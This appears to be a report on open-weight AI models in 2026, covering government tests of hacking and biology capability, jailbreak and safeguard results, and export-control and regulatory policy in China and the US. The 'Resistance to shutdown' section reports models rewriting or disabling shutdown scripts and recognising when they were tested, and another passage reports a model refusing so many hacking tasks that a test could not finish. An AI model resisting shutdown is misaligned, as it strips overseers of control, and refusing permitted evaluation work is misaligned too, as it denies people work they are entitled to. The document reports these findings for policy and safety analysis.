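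Licence terms have more force against companies that distribute or host models. A developer can cite a breach when it asks Hugging Face to take down an altered copy, and it can refuse permission to a hosting company that won't filter requests. If Moonshot's commercial conditions for K3 cover hosting companies, Moonshot could use them to require monitoring by the businesses that most people depend on to run such a large model. Published descriptions of the licence don't suggest that it has done so.

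## What government and independent testers found in the released models

In July 2026 CAISI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 thirty requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI also asked it to complete ten tasks that involved building working attacks on part of the Chrome browser, with no mention of harm, and it refused none. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers both how capable the model is of dangerous work and whether its safeguards resist misuse. These are separate questions, because a weak model may be fairly harmless even without safeguards.

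### Hacking ability in mid-2026

In its July 2026 study, UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 narrow tasks, each requiring one skill, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest eight usually take an expert with at least ten years of experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

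UK AISI uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, which narrow tasks don't show. The network has about 20 machines, and the full attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the leading models in hacking. When a model stops partway, the test can't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing over a long task.

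UK AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed the most capable closed models in hacking by 4 to 7 months. In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. They tested it on the same network and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the engine and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The score counts milestones, from crashing the engine to running any code the attacker chooses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American score on ExploitBench.

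| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws used to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network in ten attempts | 0 | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

ExploitBench does not test whether a model can find unknown flaws, because the patch shows it where to look. The average step reached on the network is also a rough measure. TechInformed points out that later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the American lead is probably larger than the averages of 17 and 28.5 suggest.

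Kimi K3's one complete attack is still important. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in. Like the networks UK AISI later used to test K3.1 Pro, the test network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It was also deliberately built with a route to the target, so the result is weak evidence that K3 could attack a well-run bank.

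Low prices make unreliable models more useful to attackers. A full-length attempt on the network cost UK AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6, and so could tolerate many failures, at least against a target that doesn't notice them.

### Results from the autumn

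Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, was a large step up in hacking ability. In September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work at Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software without human help. Anthropic had first seen this ability five months earlier in its own Claude Mythos Preview.

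Testers with less at stake also found that GLM-5.3 was more capable than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). The security company Irregular had tested GLM-5.2 in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). That model solved difficult single problems but none of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, often getting through the first stage and then failing to build on it. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

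Irregular also found that memorisation may make some scores unreliable. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorised in training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can spot the change without understanding the flaw, even without internet access. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the problem affects both sides of the comparison.

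By the end of the year, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's newer simulated networks, despite Moonshot's data filtering. Kimi K3 had been much weaker at hacking than at general work. The Decoder suggests this may be because Moonshot trained K3 largely on the outputs of Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests, leaving K3 few examples to learn from. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of such copying. Whatever the cause, Moonshot overcame most of the weakness within about three months.

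### How many months behind

Before the hacking studies, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models across hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used a method from school testing that assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of success is then 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). Fitting this formula to thousands of results gives each model a single ability score, even when models were given different tests.

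CAISI reports the scores on a scale like chess ratings, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4-Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times V4-Pro's. If V4-Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

| Open-weight model | Tester and subject | Closed model of similar ability | Gap |
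|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | UK AISI, simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

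The estimates differ partly because the tests differ. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4-Pro looked only two months behind. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included some that developers could not have trained on. Private tests tend to show a wider gap, which is a reason to give CAISI's figures more weight than the two to four months in Raschka's index for the best open-weight models of 2026.

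The narrowing from 6–10 months to 4–7 is based on a handful of models, and the gap in ability can grow even as the gap in months shrinks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026, when UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. A month of progress after that jump added more ability than a month before it. Kimi K3 was only a few months behind the leading models in July, but it never took full control of the browser engine in a test where the leading models did so about half the time.

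The lag in months between closed and open-weight models matters most to defenders. An ability usually appears first in a closed model, and security teams with access to that model can find and fix flaws before an open-weight model catches up. On these figures, defenders have about half a year, or less if they are slow to gain access.

### Biology

Governments have published much less about biology. UK AISI's study of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro covered only hacking, as did the joint assessment of Kimi K3. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. Neither institute seems to have published a measurement of how much any of these models could help someone make a biological weapon.

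Other organisations have tested biological knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 percent on a virology test on which people averaged 22.6 percent, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, as translated into Chinese in 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Much stronger models can now be downloaded. The non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

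The most recent results come from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, compares the August version of V4-Pro with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own predecessor. DeepSeek paid for the work but, according to Concordia, agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings. V4-Pro did better than people on some biological tests and could make it easier to fix failed laboratory experiments or interpret DNA sequences. Its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested, which included biology, chemistry and hacking.

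A model that outscores people on written questions about biology is a warning sign, but the score is weak evidence that the model could help someone make a weapon, because making a virus also takes materials, equipment and practical skill that a written test can't measure. The evidence on biological risk from released models is therefore weaker than that on hacking, even though biology is one of the main reasons people worry about open weights.

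### Whether the safeguards resist

Testers mostly found that the Chinese models refused requests with malicious wording but carried out dangerous work when a request looked like an ordinary technical task.

| Model | Tester | What the tester tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | CAISI, 2025 | Openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | Complied with 94% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | UK AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | Occasional refusals, which repeated attempts overcame |
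| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Openly malicious hacking requests, with and without jailbreaks | Refused most |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Building browser attacks | Refused none |
| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI | Hacking tasks and biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses | Refused none |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Building browser attacks and attacking a network | Safeguards did not prevent attempts |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | Multi-stage attacks | Refused none |

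The two sets of results for GLM-5.2 probably differ because the requests were worded differently. CAISI's thirty requests stated a harmful purpose, which a model can learn to recognise. Refusals triggered by such wording stop careless attackers more than careful ones, who would leave the purpose out or claim to be testing their own network.

Refusing every hacking task would also hinder testing and defense. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many tasks that SaferAI couldn't complete its hacking test. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. A defender in that position needs a model that will work with attack code.

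Some Chinese safeguards have improved. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of the jailbroken requests in 2025, compared with 8 percent for the American models. (NIST is the US standards agency that houses CAISI.) DeepSeek's model was also 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in its work. By July 2026, GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 public attacks of this kind that CAISI tried. Automated searches did find new attacks that worked, and they needed fewer tries than against the American closed models. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models tested but far more than the American ones.

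GLM-5.3 did not continue that progress in safeguards against hacking. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in most of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing its own models with a competitor's, but Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 and found that it refused nothing.

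Concordia's study gives the clearest estimate of how much protection a model loses without external filters. V4-Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model. Adding external guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology.

All these tests relied on prompts. CAISI did not test any model after removing its refusals, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. UK AISI did not tune the open-weight models to maximize their performance and thinks it slightly underestimated their ability. None of the testers in the table reported retraining a model to make it more dangerous, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The tests therefore do not show how much hacking or biological skill an attacker could add to a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro by retraining it.

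### Resistance to shutdown

Two Chinese organisations have also tested whether DeepSeek's models interfere with being shut down, a behaviour relevant to loss of control. In Concordia's tests, V4-Pro rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group, found that V4.1-Flash disabled shutdown software in 39 percent of tests after being warned of a coming shutdown. The figure fell to 2 percent when the instructions explicitly told the model to allow shutdown. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek and used DeepSeek's public API.

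Both groups warn that the models often seemed to recognise when they were being tested, so they could behave better or worse in ordinary use. Concordia also found that V4-Pro had limited ability to copy or improve itself. A model that interferes with a shutdown script is a minor problem for its operator today, but it would be a much bigger problem if it could also keep running without an operator.

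### How fair the comparisons are

CAISI switched the American companies' system-level safeguards off when it measured ability and on when it measured refusals. Both choices are reasonable, but readers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from either set of results.

A capability test run with the safeguards off shows the most an American closed model can do, which is more than the public can normally get from it. For an outside attacker, the practical difference between Kimi K3 and a closed model would therefore be smaller than the gap between 32 and 76 percent. A refusal test run with the safeguards on compares an American product, including its filters, with a Chinese model without filters. That is what an attacker would face, but it doesn't show that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 less carefully than OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, because the filters may have produced many of the refusals. Closed models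 can also be jailbroken, and The Next Web reported that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many requests in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

CAISI is also part of a government that wants American AI to win. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", and the White House's AI plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. The government's interest probably affects what CAISI tests and how officials present the results more than the scores themselves. CAISI reported that V4-Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. UK AISI's separate tests gave similar results for GLM-5.2's hacking ability, and Concordia, working for DeepSeek, also found weak resistance to jailbreaks.

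CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, has tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. A CAICT review found that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones give more attention to frontier risks.

### American open-weight models on the same tests

The biggest gap in the evidence is in American open-weight models. CAISI has published results alongside the Chinese models for only one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss. It included gpt-oss in a December 2025 comparison that used two hacking tests, one based on known flaws in web software (CVE-Bench) and one on problems from security competitions (Cybench).

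| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (US, open-weight) | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China, open-weight) | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (China, open-weight) | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5 (US, closed) | 65.6 | 73.5 |

In 2025, the American open-weight model was about as good at hacking as the best Chinese ones, and GPT-5 was well ahead of all of them. On these tests, whether a model was open or closed mattered more than its country of origin. The safeguard figures in the DeepSeek evaluation are less helpful for this comparison because NIST's summary combines the American models' scores without listing gpt-oss separately.

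The best like-for-like comparison of safeguards comes from HELM AIR, a benchmark run at Stanford University that scores how well models refuse many kinds of harmful requests, with a maximum score of 1. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, collected these scores in November 2025.

| Model | Country and access | Average score | System and operational risks |
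|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | US, closed | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US, closed | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 235B | China, open-weight | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US, closed | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US, open-weight | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China, open-weight | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China, open-weight | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Grok-4 | US, closed at the time | 0.40 | 0.30 |

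Alibaba's model refused more reliably than Meta's, and an American closed model had the lowest average score. The scores cover everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones, and they don't measure how easily someone could remove the refusals. Still, they show that a developer's country is a poor predictor of how reliably its models refuse.

No comparable testing seems to exist for the American releases of 2026. NIST's list of CAISI publications up to December includes assessments of 2026 models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but none of Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer or Muse Spark Open. Meta itself made the only direct comparison of dangerous knowledge in Gemma, Muse and Qwen models of about 30 billion parameters. UK AISI picked the open-weight models most likely to be best at hacking, which in mid-2026 were Chinese. That is a weaker reason for leaving out Muse Spark Open, because Meta could not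 rule out high risk in an earlier version. The model's weights are public, so CAISI or UK AISI could run its existing tests on it without Meta's permission.

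## What each government requires before weights are published

In early December 2026, neither China nor the United States had a law requiring developers to pass an independent test for catastrophic risk before releasing weights. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can stop a developer from publishing them. The Chinese and US governments could each probably stop one of their own companies if they acted in time. There is no public record of either government blocking an open-weight release, although the US government has forced a company to withdraw closed models.

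### China's rules for public AI services

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Before offering such a service to the public in mainland China, a company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Providers are responsible for what their models produce, and the regulator can fine or blacklist a provider or suspend its service.

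Graylin and Rosenwasser cite this system to argue that Beijing already reviews models before deployment, so Washington need not fear being the only one to regulate. Their argument is fair for chatbots but applies poorly to weights. The measures cover services for people in China, and uploading files to Hugging Face is not obviously such a service. A laboratory that only published weights would have no clear duty to file, but a company that used those weights to build a chatbot for the Chinese public would have to.

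Most big Chinese developers also run public services at home, so some version of their models goes through the filing anyway. This probably affects the published weights too, since Webster notes that the models have some political discipline built in. He describes the rules for domestic services as unusually well developed, especially on censorship and monitoring. But a model that avoids forbidden political topics can still build attacks on a web browser, as GLM-5.2 did for CAISI.

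The system already covers several stages of a model's development, from the training data to the finished online service. If officials became worried about biological weapons, they could add requirements to the existing rules instead of designing a new regime.

### Xi Jinping's speech and official support

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that China would keep publishing weights whatever the risk.

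Webster thinks they read too much into Xi's line on openness, which was part of the first of four views Xi offered on AI. Xi went on to call for stronger awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable, and he closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has pointed out that "control" means more here than preventing an AI system from going rogue. Webster agrees, but expects Xi would want to prevent that too.

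The phrase "open source and openness" also predates today's models, having appeared in the government's 2017 AI plan. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* adds that Xinhua, the state news agency, applied the slogan to AI chip design in March. Beijing could therefore stop companies from publishing weights and still say it supported open source. Webster's reading seems right. Xi committed China to both openness and security without telling developers which comes first when they conflict.

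China's official support for open-weight models goes beyond rhetoric. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) concluded that government backing had contributed substantially to their development but was not guaranteed to last. At the July conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body meant to help poorer countries catch up in AI. Free models are among the most useful things China can offer them. Cheung and Wang quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that accept the models to "naturally accept" Chinese technical standards too. A ban on open releases would damage China's policy of helping these countries with AI.

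Cheung and Wang also argue that open weights suit Beijing's idea of security. With the weights, ministries, banks and the armed forces can run a model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off. This explains why Beijing wants Chinese institutions to have the weights, but not why it would want them published, since a developer could supply them privately.

### The commerce ministry's meetings with companies

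Informal pressure has so far gone in the other direction. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) recounts a July 2026 Reuters report that Chinese authorities had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, even unreleased ones. According to Cheung and Wang, officials at the commerce ministry's meetings also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes consultations on related worries that Western buyers would acquire promising start-ups and that training data would leave the country.

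These worries are mostly about losing valuable technology to a rival. A rule written for that purpose could still prevent a dangerous release, because weights that stay in China are also harder for foreign criminals to get. But it would target the most valuable models, which aren't necessarily the ones that would help someone make a weapon.

It is hard to tell whether the meetings changed anything. Since then, Alibaba and Z.ai have each published one flagship and launched another without weights, while DeepSeek and Moonshot, which the reports don't name, have kept publishing weights. This pattern could reflect quiet pressure on the companies the ministry met, but it also fits Alibaba's long habit of withholding its best models for revenue and Z.ai's explanation that GLM-5.4 needs safety work. No published account describes officials asking either company to wait.

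### Proposals for tiered governance

Several Chinese legal scholars favour "tiered governance", in which the rules for an open release would depend on how capable or sensitive the technology is. Cheung and Wang describe three tiers that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed at a May 2026 roundtable held by the Intellectual Property Court of the Supreme People's Court.

| Technology | Chen's proposed rule |
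|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | The developer files with a regulator |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment apply |
| Core technology bearing on national security | No open release in principle, or a limited one under strict control |

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or could be used to find weaknesses in computer systems. This proposal addresses catastrophic risk more directly than any other in the Chinese debate, but its wording is so broad that the part on computer systems, taken literally, would already cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. A workable version would need a threshold, perhaps like OpenAI's test of whether a model gives novices meaningful help.

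None of this is law. Chen was an academic speaking at a court's event, and the court did not adopt the proposal. Another supporter of tiers led the group drafting the Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, but that is a research project that lawmakers may consult. But the idea has spread beyond universities. By late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining it to a general audience, and in August Cheung and Wang concluded that Beijing was converging on this approach.

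### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed additions to the country's list of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence (商务部, 2026). The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, including large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. The public had until 15 November to comment.

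China's proposed export controls would ban companies from exporting AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and would require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists two more proposed bans, one on the core technology of large models trained with sensitive national data and one on the core technology of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

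A commerce ministry spokesperson gave misuse as one reason for the controls, warning that non-state groups might use AI tools to attack critical infrastructure. The spokesperson also said the government wanted AI to stay under human control. The ministry that would issue the licences is therefore making a catastrophic-risk argument for limiting the spread of AI technology. But it also wants to encourage open source, and its treatment of different kinds of export reflects this.

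| How a company shares restricted AI technology | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an API, website or app | Not covered |
| Technology already public through open source or papers | Not covered |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other local installation abroad | Licence required |

The ministry expects exports with an automatic licence to go ahead more or less as soon as the company reports them. A Chinese company could therefore face closer scrutiny for installing a restricted model at one foreign bank than for publishing the weights. This is odd for a safety rule but makes more sense as industrial policy that protects technology companies sell privately and leaves open source mostly alone.

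The outright bans may matter more, because they could give officials legal grounds to block an open release. An automatic licence presumably can't cover a technology that nobody may export. Much would depend on how the ministry interprets the malicious-code ban, which could have stopped K3.1 Pro if it extends to general-purpose models that can write attacks. If the ban covers only specialised tools, a general model's hacking skill would at most put it in the restricted category, where open releases get automatic licences.

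One part of the plan took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list, including when they license it for use abroad. Each company judges for itself whether its technology is covered. It mainly has to report the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. The announcement does not mention a safety test.

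DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered by 22 October, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some upcoming models as well as recent ones. Officials can therefore learn of a release in advance and object to it. But six days is too short for a serious evaluation of how a model could be misused. The account Yuyuan Tantian presented the registrations as good news for business, writing that companies could carry on "with their commercialization efforts as usual" (quoted in Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026).

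Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, while the registration rule was in force. State media had named only DeepSeek and MiniMax, so it is unclear whether Moonshot registered or believed it had to. Either way, the government did not prevent the release.

### Why Beijing has let releases continue

Webster is sure that the Chinese government can stop a company from publishing weights, by legal or other means. He infers that officials did not consider the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. He is probably right about the government's power to do this, since these companies need its approval to operate in China. His inference is less certain, because officials may have allowed a release without assessing what the model could do.

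Webster doubts the common expectation that Beijing will act when open models begin to help dissidents, because anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese people online still has to get past identity checks and surveillance. He considers a threat to China's own computer systems a more plausible trigger. But those systems were already vulnerable to American intelligence agencies, and an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. A demonstration that AI could help create a new pathogen might also alarm the leadership. The government could then order developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals, while still letting them publish.

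Chinese officials may also think they have time. If Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, new dangers should appear in America first, and Beijing can hold back the next release once it sees them. That reasoning has weakened since Webster wrote in August, because K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind on Raschka's index.

Webster and Mark Witzke, a researcher on US–China technology policy quoted by Shen (2026), asked what China would do when its open models became as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which had alarmed governments in April. Witzke thought Beijing might then find them too dangerous to release. A Chinese company's model, K3.1 Pro, reached roughly that level in one kind of hacking test, and the government let the company publish the weights. But the government may not have known how capable the model was, because UK AISI's results came out more than a month after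 the weights.

### American export law and published weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world. The framework exempted published weights, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that this left most open AI development outside the controls. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, and had not replaced the framework's controls on weights by August 2026.

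Keeping the framework would have made little difference to open models. It was meant to stop other countries from obtaining weights that American companies wanted to keep private, so OpenAI could have released gpt-oss under it without asking for permission.

The US government may have a legal tool for controlling weights that a company has not yet published, although Cheung and Wang conclude that it has none for controlling weights at all. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking.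 Graylin and Rosenwasser call the licence requirement the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model. The department later reversed its decision on Fable 5.

The US government can make a company withdraw a model almost overnight, and it used that power on closed models. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised that customers could use it regardless of borders.

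The government might try a similar directive on an American company that was about to publish weights. The company could challenge it in court, possibly on free-speech grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. The argument is weaker for weights, because people can't read them as they read code. Anthropic obeyed its directive at once, and if another company did the same and sued later, its release would still be delayed.

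### Voluntary testing and the exclusion of open models

American officials have encouraged open models too. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the choice between open and closed release to developers but called on the federal government to create a supportive environment for open models. CAISI's tests before release are voluntary, and it cannot block a model that does badly.

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary 30-day review of models' hacking ability before release. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls the government's review programme voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses risks export controls or some other intervention. Little about the programme is public, but he reports that it apparently excludes open-weight models.

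MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. Both opposed suggestions from some officials that the government would restrict Chinese open models as punishment for allegedly copying American ones through distillation. He thinks the campaign went too far and ended up exempting all open models from review, including American ones. If he is right, Meta could publish Muse Spark Open in October without a check that the government expected of closed models. Open models have the stronger case for review, because a company can't take back weights once it has published them.

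Defenders of the exclusion usually argue that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because attackers can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation. This answer is weak because a closed model's developer can cut those people off. A better answer is that reviewers could test an open model after tampering with it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

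### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the strongest binding rule in either country that clearly applies to published weights. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has no exemption for open-weight models. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a model. The law defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes offering the weights for download. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it.

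The duty to follow the framework gives some legal force to companies' own promises. If Meta commits to testing an open-weight model before release by retraining it in dangerous subjects, and then skips the test, it could be breaking the law. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is a small sum for Meta. The law doesn't let any official block a release, and each company sets its own standard. Small models like Muse Glimmer are almost certainly below the law's computing threshold.

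New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier developers, takes effect in 2027, and Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in May 2026. California would struggle to enforce SB 53 against a Chinese company with no business in the state. Some Chinese flagship models may also fall below SB 53's computing threshold, because their developers have had far less computing power than US developers.

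### Proposals in Washington

Three major proposals in Congress could give the federal government the power to block dangerous AI models, which it now lacks. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator with that power in the Commerce Department, but none had become law by 4 December. For open weights, when the regulator can act matters more than how strong its powers are. Schiff's bill would require approval before an advanced model is released, when a refusal can still keep the weights private. An order issued after publication would mostly affect companies that host the model.

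Other proposals single out Chinese models. Cheung and Wang report that by July 2026 the debate in Washington had turned to banning open-weight models from certain countries or labelling models with their country of origin. The AI reporter Tony Peng objects that a ban would stop legitimate American companies from using the models, while criminals abroad would still download them. MacCarthy, who wants to ban only models that fail a safety review, replies that most people get weights from Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these companies.

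MacCarthy has a point about the largest models, but a ban would do much less to stop a group that already has a copy and its own hardware. Banning models by origin is also harder to justify than banning those that fail a test, because it would block a harmless Chinese model and leave a dangerous American one available. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls altogether and would rely more on the firms that provide access to models.

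Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes giving American companies protection from antitrust law, which the leading laboratories want so that they can cooperate on security, if they publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. This would add an outside check before publication, which the United States now lacks. However, it would bind only companies that wanted the protection, and a fixed schedule could pressure evaluators to approve a model on time.

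### Could either state stop a dangerous release?

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Filing for public services; registration before exporting listed technologies | State transparency laws; no federal test before release |
| Official encouragement | Xi's speech; automatic licences proposed for open source | AI Action Plan |
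| Informal pressure | Commerce ministry meetings on limiting foreign access | Voluntary review, apparently without open models |
| Main proposals | Tiered governance; export bans on some AI technologies | Three proposals in Congress; limits on Chinese models; antitrust safe harbour |
| Could it stop a domestic release? | Almost certainly | Probably, but a court might overrule it |
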